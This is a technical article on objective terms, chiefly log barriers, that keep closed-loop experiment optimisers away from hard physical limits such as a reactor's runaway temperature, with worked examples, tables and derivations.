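# Objective terms that reward distance from hard physical limits in experiment optimisation

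## Hard limits, margins and why optimisers use them up

In closed-loop experiment optimisation, an algorithm called the optimiser chooses the settings for each physical experiment based on the measured results of earlier runs. Chemists use it to raise reaction yields, and engineers use it to tune machines and controllers. Many such experiments have a hard limit, a physical threshold that damages equipment, destroys a sample or ends the run if crossed. Performance often keeps improving right up to that threshold, so an optimiser that maximises performance alone tends to leave no margin. One remedy is to change the objective so that it also rewards distance from the limit.

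An optimiser might set the feed rate and heating of a stirred chemical reactor. Yield rises with temperature, but above 200 °C the reaction heats itself faster than the jacket can cool it, which ruins the batch and possibly the vessel. If T(x) is the peak temperature in °C at settings x, the constraint function h(x) = 200 − T(x) is positive on the safe side of the limit and zero on it. The margin is the value of h at the chosen settings, so a run that peaks at 190 °C has a margin of 10 kelvin. Milder limits are common in chemistry. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022) gives the example of the solvent's boiling point, which caps a reaction in water at 100 °C and one in tetrahydrofuran at 66 °C.

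### How the optimiser picks the next run

Bayesian optimisation is the usual method when each run is slow or expensive. It starts with a handful of runs, fits a probabilistic model to the results, uses the model to score candidate settings, runs the best-scoring one and refits the model. The scoring rule has to balance settings that look good against settings whose results are still uncertain. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware this way in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They suggest starting with about four more runs than there are parameters to tune, and say that tens of runs in total may be enough.

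The model is nearly always a Gaussian process. At every setting x it gives a mean μ(x), the best estimate of the unknown function there, and a standard deviation σ(x), the uncertainty of that estimate. The user chooses a kernel in advance, which sets how quickly the correlation between two results falls as their settings move apart. σ(x) is therefore small near past runs and grows with distance from them. One Gaussian process can model the yield and a second the constraint function. More runs reduce σ(x), because it measures uncertainty about the underlying function, but they don't remove the scatter between repeated runs at the same setting, which is a separate quantity.

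The optimiser can decide whether a setting is safe enough to try by computing a lower confidence bound on the margin, μ(x) − βσ(x). Suppose the model predicts a margin of 10 K with a standard deviation of 4 K. The setting passes with β = 2, where the bound is 2 K, but fails with β = 3, where it is −2 K. If the model is right, the true margin lies below the bound with probability 2.3% in the first case and 0.13% in the second. Most hardware studies fix β at 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues describe this as a heuristic that often invalidates the formal safety guarantees but still produces usefully cautious behaviour.

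### Why the optimum lies on the limit

If performance still rises in some direction from a setting strictly inside the safe region, a small enough step in that direction stays safe and performs better, so that setting is not the best one. The best setting is therefore either a peak, where performance has levelled off in every direction, or a point on some boundary. If yield climbs all the way to the 200 °C limit, the optimum is at the limit and has a margin of zero.

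Process engineers have worked with this fact for decades. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an active constraint as one that should be kept at its limiting value for operation to be economically optimal. Skogestad regards tracking such constraints as usually the most important part of running a plant well. In experimental design, the clearest evidence comes from *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (Tian, Zuniga and colleagues, 2024), which examined nine engineering problems, including a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a gas compressor, and found that the best design lay on at least one limit in all nine. The paper illustrates the reason with an aircraft wing, which improves as material is removed until it starts to break.

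The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problems come from a benchmark suite for constrained optimisation, which is unlikely to include a problem whose limits never mattered. Tian and colleagues also make an exception for limits that a user imposes artificially, where the optimum may well lie in the interior. Whether a given limit binds can also change with conditions. *ECCBO* (2024) demonstrates this in the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard simulated test case, where a limit on the concentration of one component does not affect the optimum when a feed runs at 1 kg/s but becomes active at 1.9 kg/s. The limits there concern composition and not damage, but a reactor that could overheat might behave the same way, with ample margin at one feed rate and none at another.

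The shadow price puts a number on the pull towards a limit. Let F(m) be the best performance available when the optimiser must keep a margin of at least m. The shadow price is

λ = −dF/dm,

the performance gained per unit of margin given up at the optimum. With a single setting it equals f′(x)/|h′(x)|, the slope of performance divided by the steepness of the constraint function. If yield rises by 0.3 percentage points per kelvin close to 200 °C, the shadow price is 0.3 points per kelvin, and keeping 10 K in hand costs about 3 points. It costs somewhat more than that if the yield curve flattens as it climbs, because the curve is then steeper further back. At an interior peak the shadow price is zero and a little margin is free.

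### What goes wrong at zero margin

Operating exactly on a limit is risky because the equipment can miss the intended settings, the limit can move and the model can misplace it. Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021) point out in *Golem* that experiment planners generally treat conditions as exact and reproducible, although dispensers and thermostats add random error to them. If that error is symmetric and the intended setting lies on the limit, half of all runs cross it.

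Drift is slower and more one-sided. Suppose deposits on the cooling jacket raise the peak temperature by 0.2 K per run. A 10 K margin lasts 50 runs, but with no margin the peak exceeds the limit after the first run's deposits. Newcomer (2012), in the Sandia National Laboratories report *A New Approach to Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, describes the same calculation for ageing components, in which engineers fit a trend to the margin and read off an "alarm age", after which they can no longer assert that enough of the components will meet their requirements. Model error can cause a violation even without drift. A model fitted to a dozen runs may place the limit a few kelvin too high. A 10 K margin absorbs that error, but an optimiser that leaves no margin will exceed the true limit whenever the model overestimates it.

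How much it matters if an experiment crosses a limit depends on whether the experimenter can undo the result. If a failed run wastes only an hour, crossing the limit is a good way to find out where it is. Tian and colleagues' method deliberately searches a little beyond the estimated boundary. It admits candidates whose predicted probability of being feasible is up to one standard deviation of the prediction below one half. On nearly all their benchmarks, it did at least as well as rival methods that stayed further inside the boundary. They acknowledge that the method does not account for broken material or a burnt-out motor.

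The field therefore separates constrained Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the final answer to respect the limits, from safe Bayesian optimisation, which needs every run to respect them. *ECCBO* cites earlier tests on the Williams–Otto reactor in which constrained Bayesian optimisation often chose set-points far beyond the limits and held them until the next update. Such violations are tolerable when they only produce an off-specification product, but not when they can break the equipment. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an operator who wants to tune a machine without exceeding the temperature that breaks it, and who has only noisy measurements of how close the machine is to that temperature. If the machine breaks, there is no next run in which to correct the estimate.

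### Four ways to measure margin

"Margin" on its own means the value of the constraint function, in the units of the limit. Three other measures are also common, and any two of the four can give conflicting results.

One way to measure distance from a limit is by how far the controls can move before reaching it. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) relates this distance to the margin, which is the slack in the constraint. Enough slack guarantees that every setting within a given radius of the current point is safe, and the slack needed depends on the radius and on how sensitive the constraint is to the settings near that point. To a first approximation, the distance is the margin divided by the sensitivity.

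Another measure, which Newcomer calls the k-factor, is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, k determines the probability of crossing the limit, which is the last of the four measures. A k above 2.576 then means a probability of at most 0.5%. For other distributions the probability can be higher. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only that it is at most 1/(1 + k²), or 13% at the same k. Some optimisers deliberately use this more conservative bound. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes one such method, for tuning photobioreactors.

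Two recipes for the 200 °C reactor show how much the measures can differ. Recipe A's peak temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 190 °C and a standard deviation of 5 K, and it rises by 5 K for each 1% of extra feed. Recipe B's peak has a mean of 194 °C and a standard deviation of 2 K, and it rises by 1 K for each 1% of extra feed, but it is not normally distributed. In 97% of runs, B's peak has a mean of 193.8 °C and a standard deviation of 1.6 K, and in the other 3% a sticking valve raises it to 201 °C.

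| Measure of margin | Recipe A | Recipe B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint units | 10 K | 6 K | A |
| Distance in feed rate | 2% | 6% | B |
| Noise standard deviations | 2 | 3 | B |
| Probability of crossing per run | 2.3% | 3.0% | A |

With normal scatter B would cross in only 0.13% of runs, and the last row would favour it heavily.

For an irreversible limit, the probability of crossing it matters most, but it is also the hardest measure to estimate. Estimating a probability of 0.1% directly takes thousands of runs, a few of which would wreck the reactor. The objective therefore has to use a margin proxy, a measured or predicted quantity that stands in for the true margin. The table shows that the choice of proxy can determine which recipe scores best.

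### Margin terms, tightened constraints and interlocks

A margin term is any part of the objective that rewards more margin. It differs from a tightened constraint, which moves the limit inward by a fixed amount, say from 200 to 190 °C, and leaves the objective unchanged. Process engineers call the resulting gap back-off. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) defines it as the distance between the actual operating point and the nominally optimal one, and minimises the lost profit. Better control can reduce the back-off needed to absorb disturbances, and *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* gives a way to estimate how much a given control scheme needs.

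When the constraint is tightened to 190 °C, the optimum moves to 190 °C for the same reason it sat on the old limit, because nothing in the objective rewards staying further away. A margin term adds that reward, so the optimiser trades yield for margin until more margin is no longer worth the yield lost. The final margin depends on the shadow price of the limit and is usually smaller when yield rises steeply.

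An interlock is a hardware device, such as a relief valve or a temperature switch that cuts the heating, and it does not depend on the optimiser's model. Automatic overrides in process control serve a similar purpose but intervene more gently. In one of Skogestad's case studies, a controller on a gas and oil well takes over the feed valve when the well pressure falls to 170 bar, because lower pressure may damage the reservoir. An interlock can protect a reactor when the model is badly wrong, whereas a margin term or a tightened constraint may not. But a run aborted by an interlock often yields no performance value, and the interlock has its own sensor, delay and failure rate. A laboratory where a failure could do serious harm would keep the interlock whatever the objective contains.

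There are three kinds of margin term. A log-barrier penalty is proportional to minus the logarithm of the margin, so it grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero. A risk-sensitive objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for instance through conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases. A margin reward counts margin directly as a benefit, either as a bonus added to performance or as a second objective.

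### A test problem

A one-variable problem is enough to compare them. Performance equals the setting, f(x) = x, and x can take any value from 0 to 1.2. In the model, the hard limit is at x = 1, so h(x) = 1 − x, but the equipment will accept settings beyond it. The realised setting is x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, independent from run to run. The shadow price is 1, so each 0.01 of margin lowers performance by 0.01. Margin in constraint units equals the distance from the setting to the limit, and because the noise has the same Gaussian distribution at every setting, all four measures rank settings the same way.

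An optimiser that ignores the limit chooses x = 1.2. One that enforces it on the intended setting, with no margin term, chooses x = 1 and crosses the limit in half of the runs. For an intended setting x, the probability of crossing is Φ(−(1 − x)/0.02), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Setting x | Margin | Margin in noise standard deviations | Crossing probability per run | Chance of 100 runs without a crossing |
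|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 50% | effectively zero |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 15.9% | about 3 in 100 million |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.13% | 87% |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.003% | 99.7% |

The last column matters most when a crossing is irreversible. A 2.3% risk per run leaves only a 10% chance of completing a hundred runs without a crossing. Moving from 0.96 to 0.94 lowers performance by 0.02 and raises that chance to 87%.

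Aldeghi and colleagues look for settings that tolerate imprecise equipment by averaging performance over the noise, but this does not move the optimiser off the limit at x = 1. The mean of x + ε is x, and its variance is 0.0004 at every setting, so neither the average nor an added penalty on variance favours a setting below the limit. The optimiser would stop short only if crossing the limit lowered the recorded performance, or if the objective included the margin.

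## How much margin a log-barrier penalty produces

A log barrier adds margin to the objective directly. For an experiment with constraint functions h₁ to h_m, where m now counts the limits, the optimiser maximises

B(x) = f(x) + η Σᵢ log hᵢ(x).

Here f is performance, the logarithm is natural, and the barrier weight η is positive and has the units of performance. Halving a margin lowers B by 0.69η, whether the margin falls from 20 K to 10 K or from 2 K to 1 K. Because a margin can halve any number of times before it reaches zero, B falls without bound towards every limit, and its maximum lies strictly inside the safe region. For now, we assume that the experimenter knows the constraint functions exactly. If the experimenter has to estimate them, the same formula uses estimated margins.

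### Margin equals η divided by the shadow price

The gradient of the barrier objective is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η Σᵢ ∇hᵢ(x)/hᵢ(x).

Each limit pushes the solution towards the interior with a force inversely proportional to its margin. *Interior-point methods*, a chapter of the textbook *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe, 2004), compares this to a particle in a force field. The objective pulls the particle towards the limits, the limits repel it, and it comes to rest where the forces cancel.

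With one setting and one limit, the forces cancel where f′(x) = η|h′(x)|/h(x). Dividing both sides by |h′(x)| leaves the shadow price λ on the left, so

h(x) = η/λ.

The same holds for several limits. Setting ∇B to zero gives ∇f = −Σᵢ (η/hᵢ)∇hᵢ. This is the optimality condition for a problem in which each limit i is tightened by its margin hᵢ and has Lagrange multiplier η/hᵢ. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization*, write the relation as each limit's multiplier times its margin equals η.

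The formula gives the η needed for a chosen margin. In the 200 °C reactor, where yield rises by 0.3 percentage points per kelvin near the limit, a margin of 10 K requires η = 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The shadow price in the formula is the one at the optimiser's final point, which can differ from the one at the limit. If performance is −(x − 1)² and the limit is at x = 1, the peak lies on the limit and the shadow price there is zero. The margin is still finite, because the shadow price at a margin h is 2h. Setting 2h = η/h with η = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.07.

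In the test problem, B(x) = x + η log(1 − x). Its derivative, 1 − η/(1 − x), is zero at x = 1 − η, so the margin from the limit at x = 1 is η. Setting η = 0.06 gives a margin of three noise standard deviations.

If performance rises twice as fast, f(x) = 2x, with the same η, the margin halves to 0.03, or 1.5 standard deviations. The crossing probability rises from 0.13% to 6.7% per run, and the chance of 100 runs without a crossing drops from 87% to about one in a thousand. The margin is therefore thinnest where performance rises fastest toward the limit. That is sensible if a crossing only spoils a batch, because the same margin sacrifices more yield there, but it is a serious weakness if the limit is irreversible. A new catalyst that made yield climb by 1 point per kelvin would cut the reactor's margin from 10 K to 3 K, even though the thermostat would be no more accurate and a runaway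 no less destructive. The margin η/λ also doesn't depend on the noise level, so a barrier with a given weight leaves the same margin for a precise thermostat as for a poor one.

A power barrier makes the margin less sensitive to the shadow price λ than a log barrier does. It subtracts η/hᵖ from performance, for some p > 0, and its first-order condition gives a margin of h = (ηp/λ)^(1/(p+1)). With p = 1 the margin is √(η/λ), so doubling λ reduces it by 29%, compared with 50% under the log barrier. If η is reset to 0.0036 to keep the margin at 0.06 when λ = 1, the margin at λ = 2 is 0.042, and the chance that none of 100 runs crosses the limit is 18%. As p grows, the margin depends less on λ and the penalty behaves more like a tightened constraint.

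### The most a barrier can cost

When f(x) = cx in the test problem, the margin η/c shrinks as the slope c increases, but the performance given up is always c × η/c = η. With a tightened constraint, the margin is fixed and the performance given up varies with the shadow price.

For convex problems the cost has a general upper bound. If f and every hᵢ are concave, a barrier on m limits lowers performance by at most mη. The proof takes a few lines. Let x_η be the barrier optimum, fix λᵢ = η/hᵢ(x_η), and define

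L(x) = f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢhᵢ(x).

L is concave and its gradient at x_η is zero, so x_η maximises it. Each term λᵢhᵢ equals η there, which makes the maximum f(x_η) + mη. At the best safe setting x*, every hᵢ is at least zero, so f(x*) ≤ L(x*) ≤ f(x_η) + mη.

The bound holds with equality in the test problem, where m = 1, but it can be very loose in an experiment with many limits, because it counts even limits that the optimum never comes near. *Interior-point proximal methods for nonsmooth optimization in Hilbert spaces with cone-ordered constraints* (2026) derives a similar quantity for the log barrier with a continuum of limits, such as a temperature limit at every point of a reactor wall. Shadow price times margin, summed over the constraint set, equals the barrier weight times the size of the set, so the size of the set replaces m.

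Without concavity the bound can fail badly. If performance in the test problem were e^(−10(1 − x)), which rises ever faster towards the limit, the best setting at η = 0.20 would have a margin of 0.026 and lose 0.23 of performance, slightly more than η. At η = 0.22 the best setting would jump to x = 0, where the margin is 1 and almost all the performance is lost. The jump occurs because moving away from the limit reduces performance sharply at first but hardly at all beyond the steep stretch, while the logarithmic term keeps increasing. An experimenter who suspects a yield curve of this shape should compute the barrier optimum at several weights before relying on any one of them.

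### Why η has to stay fixed

Most of the theory of log barriers comes from interior-point methods, which use the barrier to compute a solution and then remove it. The barrier method that Fiacco and McCormick proposed in the 1960s maximises B for one value of η, reduces η, and maximises again from the last optimum. It stops when mη is below the error the user will accept. *Interior-point methods* recommends dividing η by about 10 to 20 each time, and gives an example with 100 limits in which mη falls from 100 to below 10⁻⁶. It states that the intermediate optima have "no significance beyond the fact that" they lead to the solution.

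Reducing η gradually makes the computation manageable. When η is small, the curvature of B changes very rapidly near a limit, so Newton's method, which relies on a local quadratic approximation, does badly from a poor starting point. *An adaptive interior-point method with backtracking line search for convex constrained optimization* (2026) notes that the constant governing how fast the curvature changes can grow exponentially with 1/η.

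In an experiment, η must stay fixed for the barrier to maintain a lasting margin. If η falls from 0.06 to 0.006 and then 0.0006 in the test problem, the margin shrinks, and the probability of crossing the limit on each run rises from 0.13% to 38% and then 49%. The barrier must also be part of the objective that the user supplies. If the user instead gives a standard interior-point solver the limits as ordinary constraints, the solver shrinks its own internal barrier and leaves no lasting margin.

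Recent work still mostly treats the barrier as something to remove. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) defines the barrier method by a sequence of weights that goes to zero, and *Continuation methods for higher-order topology optimization* (2026) plots the barrier objective at weights of 2.9, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1 to show its minimum approaching the constrained one. An exception comes from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short sequence of inputs with a model and applies only the first. In *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (2015), Feller and Ebenbauer note that the weight could decrease between time steps, but they use only fixed values and design the controller to be stable at any of them.

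A fixed weight has a second advantage when a change in operating conditions makes a limit active, as in the Williams–Otto reactor. The barrier makes the optimum's path bend gradually near the limit instead of abruptly when it reaches it. For performance −(x − a)² with the limit at x = 1 and η = 0.01, moving the peak a from 0.9 to 1.0 to 1.1 gives margins of 0.1, 0 and 0 without a barrier, and 0.137, 0.071 and 0.037 with one. *A Barrier-Metric First-Order Method for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses this property, which it calls "barrier smoothing", by placing a log barrier in an inner problem so that the inner solution is a differentiable function of the outer variables, even where the set of active limits changes.

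### How the description of a limit changes the margin

Multiplying a constraint function by a positive constant does not change the optimum. Since log(1000h) = log h + log 1000, measuring the reactor's margin in millikelvin only adds a constant to B. The units of the settings do not affect the optimum either. The units of performance do matter, because η has the same units. If the experimenter records yield as a fraction instead of a percentage and leaves η at 3, the shadow price becomes 0.003 per kelvin and the formula gives a margin of 1,000 K.

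Listing the same limit twice doubles its margin, because the barrier then contains 2η log h and the first-order condition gives h = 2η/λ. This could easily happen by accident if, for instance, two thermocouples sit at the same hot spot and the experimenter enters a 200 °C limit for each. The reactor's margin then goes from 10 K to 20 K, although the hazard is unchanged.

Even a limit that can never bind affects the margin. Suppose the test problem gains a second limit at x = 1.1, beyond the first. The safe region is unchanged, but with η = 0.06 the margin to the first limit rises from 0.06 to 0.088. In *Central Path Art*, Catteau, Glancy and colleagues (2025) credit the mathematician György Sonnevend with the general principle that the central path depends on the algebraic description of the problem and not directly on its geometry. The central path is the curve that the optimum traces as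 η varies. At very large η it ends at the analytic centre, the point where the product of the margins is greatest. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in their lecture slides that two sets of inequalities can describe the same region but have different analytic centres.

The remedy is to delete redundant limits and give each remaining one its own weight ηᵢ, so that its margin is ηᵢ/λᵢ. An experimenter can then put more weight on a limit whose violation would destroy the vessel than on one whose violation would spoil the product. Freund's *Projective Transformations for Interior Point Methods, Part I* generalises the analytic centre to one with a separate positive weight on each limit's logarithm.

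Re-expressing a limit non-linearly also changes the margin. Suppose the reaction rate doubles with every 10 K, and the experimenter limits the rate to its value at 200 °C instead of limiting the temperature. The two limits forbid exactly the same settings. As a fraction of the maximum rate, the new constraint function is 1 − 2^(−h/10), where h is the margin in kelvin. The first-order condition, with yield still rising by 0.3 points per kelvin, gives these margins:

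| Barrier weight η (points) | Margin with a temperature limit | Margin with a rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 K | 3.0 K |
| 3 | 10 K | 7.6 K |
| 9 | 30 K | 16 K |

The margins nearly agree at small weights because a smooth curve is almost straight close to the limit, and a linear change of scale doesn't affect the margin. Further from the limit, the rate has fallen so far that cooling the reactor by another kelvin adds little to the rate margin, so the barrier rewards it less. If the main disturbance is thermostat error of roughly constant size in kelvin, temperature is the better variable for the barrier, because equal margins then give equal protection.

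### At and beyond the limit

The logarithm of zero or a negative number has no real value, so B is undefined at or beyond the limit. A faulty sensor can report a negative margin for a safe run, which leaves the optimiser with no score for that run. Averaging over the noise does not help. Gaussian noise gives every intended setting in the test problem some chance of crossing the limit, so the mean of log(1 − x − ε) does not exist for any of them. The plain barrier can be applied only to the margin of the intended setting, so the noise level does not affect the result.

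Relaxed barriers fill the gap. They keep the logarithm down to some small margin δ and continue it below δ with a function that has a value everywhere. Feller and Ebenbauer's penalty is −log h for h > δ, and their simplest extension for h ≤ δ is the quadratic

½[((h − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − log δ.

At h = δ it matches the logarithm in value, slope and curvature. They also describe higher polynomials and an exponential, exp(1 − h/δ) − 1 − log δ, which rises faster beyond the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains language models under constraints, uses a straight line instead and gradually reduces the weight η. The penalty's slope then never exceeds η/δ, so δ has to shrink faster than η or the penalty will be too shallow to enforce the limit.

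The extensions produce different margins when the slope of performance is steep. The table gives the margin in the test problem for increasing slopes, with η = 0.06 and δ = 0.02. A negative margin means the setting is beyond the limit.

| Slope of performance | Plain log barrier | Exponential extension | Quadratic extension | Straight-line extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
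| 2 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.013 | −0.200 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0004 | −0.013 | −0.200 |
| 12 | 0.005 | −0.008 | −0.040 | −0.200 |

All four give the same margin as long as the plain barrier's margin is larger than δ. When the slope of performance exceeds η/δ = 3, the straight-line extension is never steep enough to offset the gain in performance, and the optimiser goes to x = 1.2, the end of the range. With the curved extensions, the optimum moves more gradually as the slope increases, but it still crosses the limit if the slope is high enough.

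A relaxed barrier loses the log barrier's guarantee that the optimum is strictly safe whenever the constraint functions are correct. Its penalty for crossing the limit is finite, so a large enough gain in performance can outweigh it. Feller and Ebenbauer acknowledge this and prove a weaker guarantee for their controllers. For a given set of starting states from which a strictly safe plan exists, the designer can compute in advance a bound on the largest possible violation, and can bring that bound below any chosen tolerance by making δ small enough. The result assumes a known linear model and no disturbances, conditions that an experiment on an unfamiliar reaction would not meet.

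In return, the optimiser can score every run, including one whose sensor reports a crossing. The average over Gaussian noise also exists, so the noise level can influence the margin. To keep the intended setting off the limit, δ should be smaller than η divided by the highest shadow price the experimenter considers plausible. In the reactor, with η = 3 points and a shadow price of at most 1 point per kelvin, δ should be below 3 K. Feller and Ebenbauer also note that each limit can have its own δ, so a designer can give the smallest value to the limits whose violation would do physical damage.

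## Log barriers on limits learned during the experiment

With an unfamiliar reaction, the experimenter does not know the constraint function and can only estimate the margin from noisy sensor readings. Each reading comes from a run that could cross the limit, because learning which settings bring the reactor to 200 °C requires running it fairly hot. Usmanova and colleagues therefore require every run to be safe, including trials whose only purpose is to measure a slope.

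Some algorithms meet this requirement by maximising the barrier objective in small steps, each short enough to be safe given the readings so far. Others include the barrier in the acquisition function of Bayesian optimisation and use the fitted model to estimate the distance from the limit.

### Steps that keep half the margin

Usmanova and colleagues designed LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) for this problem. It maximises the barrier objective without fitting a model of the experiment. At each step it repeats the current setting x several times and averages the readings to get an estimated margin ĥ. It then tries settings a short distance ν away in random directions and estimates slopes from the changes in the readings. It draws these trial settings from a sphere around x rather than from a Gaussian distribution, which would place a few of them far from x. The radius ν is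 small enough that every point on the sphere is safe.

The estimated slopes and margins give an estimate of the barrier gradient,

g = ∇f̂ + η Σᵢ ∇ĥᵢ/ĥᵢ,

and the algorithm moves in that direction. To decide how far to move, it uses a more cautious estimate of the margin,

h_low = ĥ − (σ/√n) √ln(1/p).

Here σ is the sensor noise, n is the number of readings averaged, and p is the accepted probability that the true margin is below h_low.

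Let θ be a cautious upper estimate of how fast the margin changes along the step, and let M be a known bound on how fast that rate can itself change. A step of length r then uses up at most θr + ½Mr² of margin. LB-SGD keeps r below

h_low / (2θ + √(M h_low)),

which limits the loss to half of h_low. With several limits, the tightest of these bounds applies.

Suppose readings from the reactor average a margin of 10 K with a standard error of 1 K. With p = 0.001, h_low is 7.4 K. If the peak temperature rises by at most 6 K for each 1% of extra feed, and M is 0.5 in the matching units, the algorithm may increase the feed by up to 0.53%. This leaves a margin of at least 4.1 K, even if the true margin started at only 7.4 K.

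An earlier version of the method, in *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2020), based the step size on the steepest slope the margin could have anywhere in the search range. If that slope were 20 K per 1% of feed, the feed to the same reactor could increase by only 0.18%. LB-SGD can take longer steps because it measures the local slope and needs a bound only on the curvature.

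A second cap shortens the steps where the barrier curves sharply. In the test problem with η = 0.06, exact readings and a start at x = 0, the half-margin rule reduces the margin from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The second cap then limits the steps, and the margin falls to 0.15, then 0.12, and gradually approaches 0.06.

The step rule alone makes the search safe, whatever direction the algorithm moves in. Each step carries a small risk that h_low was too high, and these risks add up over steps and limits. To keep the total risk to 1% over 100 steps with one limit, the user sets p to 0.0001. This lowers h_low only slightly, to 3.0 standard errors below the average reading instead of 2.6.

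### What the experimenter has to know in advance

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The experimenter must know one setting that is safe with some margin, because otherwise even the first run might cross the limit. They must also know upper bounds on the slopes and curvatures of the performance and constraint functions. Usmanova and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee safety without some assumption about the constraints. The sensor noise must average to zero, have a known size and contain few extreme values.

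The last assumption is that from any setting close to one or more limits, some direction increases the margins to all of those limits at once. A safe region that narrows to a point between two limits would violate this, since moving away from one limit there means moving towards the other.

A safe starting point is usually easy to find, such as a dose of zero in drug dosing or a cool run with a poor yield in the reactor. The curvature bound is harder to set. A chemist who has never run a reaction near its runaway temperature has little basis for estimating how sharply the temperature curve can bend there, and a bound that is too low invalidates the step rule.

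### Why readings near the limit are expensive

The barrier gradient has magnitude η/h, where h is the estimated margin, so a small error in h can cause a large error in the gradient. To first order, an error e in h changes this magnitude by ηe/h². Halving the margin makes the gradient error four times as large for the same e. Averaging n readings reduces noise only by a factor of √n, so the optimiser needs 16 times as many readings to restore the same accuracy.

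The table gives the numbers for the test problem with η = 0.06, if each margin reading has a standard deviation of 0.02.

| True margin | Barrier's push, η/h | Error in the push from one reading | Readings needed for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 45 |
| 0.03 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 712 |

Sensor errors of equal size also change the push by unequal amounts. At a true margin of 0.03, the correct push is 2, but a reading of 0.01 gives 6 and a reading of 0.05 gives 1.2. The estimated push is therefore biased even when the sensor is unbiased. A negative reading would reverse the push and send the optimiser towards the limit. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replace any average below a small positive value with that value.

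Slopes also become harder to measure when the margin is small, because the trial points must then lie closer to x. The true differences between readings shrink while the noise stays the same. A smaller η leads the search to a smaller margin, so the number of runs LB-SGD needs rises steeply as η falls.

### How the barrier keeps the search moving

If h_low fell to zero, the longest permitted step would also be zero and the search would stop. The barrier prevents this by pushing the optimiser away from any limit it gets too close to. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with enough readings per step, h_low stays above cη with high probability throughout the search. The constant c depends on the slopes of the constraint functions and on the number of limits.

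This floor is far below the margin where the search normally settles. In the most favourable case, c is 0.04 with one limit, 0.001 with two and 0.00002 with three. With η = 0.06 and one limit, the floor is 0.0025, whereas the optimum has a margin of 0.06. The floor is useful mainly in the proof, where it keeps the steps from shrinking to zero.

The same repulsion can protect a controller that adjusts settings continuously. In extremum seeking, a controller makes small probing changes to its inputs and follows the measured improvement, again without a model. *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) adds a log barrier to the controller's objective and bases its safety proof on the barrier's repulsion rather than on the pull of the optimum. The proof therefore covers some non-concave constraint functions, which earlier results of this kind excluded.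 Apart from the proof, the evidence comes from simulations.

Usmanova and colleagues also tested LB-SGD in simulation, on problems whose optimum lay on the boundary. They compared it with SafeOpt, an established form of safe Bayesian optimisation that tries only settings its model can certify as safe. On a quadratic problem with four settings to tune, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements and took 0.8 seconds of computing time, against 213 seconds for a faster variant of SafeOpt. However, LB-SGD finds only a local optimum. These runs also reduced η by 30% every few steps, so they tested whether the search was safe, not whether it left a lasting margin.

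### A barrier on the predicted mean

Bayesian optimisation already has a model of the constraint function, so the barrier can use the model's predictions at untested settings. The main choice is which prediction to put inside the logarithm.

Pourmohamad and Lee (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization via Barrier Functions*, use the predicted mean. Let μ_f and σ_f be the model's mean and standard deviation for performance, and μᵢ and σᵢ those for the margin to limit i. Written for maximisation, their rule picks the setting with the highest value of

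μ_f + σ_f² Σᵢ [log μᵢ − σᵢ²/(2μᵢ²)].

The bracket approximates the average of the logarithm over the model's uncertainty. The exact average does not exist for a Gaussian prediction, so Pourmohamad and Lee use a second-order expansion around the mean. Their main formula has a plus sign before the second term in the bracket, but they derive a minus sign in the appendix. With a plus sign, that term would outweigh the logarithm close to the predicted limit and reward the optimiser for approaching it.

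The rule weights the barrier by the variance of the performance prediction, σ_f², instead of a fixed value. The barrier is strong in unexplored regions and weakens as runs accumulate, so it leaves no lasting margin. The weight also scales with the square of the performance units, so recording yield as a fraction instead of a percentage would shrink the margin by a factor of 100.

The larger problem is that the rule may accept a setting whose predicted mean is safe but whose true margin is very uncertain. Suppose the reactor's model predicts margins of 10 K and 3 K for two settings, each with a standard deviation of 4 K, and predicts 2.1 points more yield for the second. If the yield predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the barrier weight is 0.25. The barrier then favours the first setting by only 0.5 points, so the optimiser picks the second, which has a 23% chance of crossing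 the limit.

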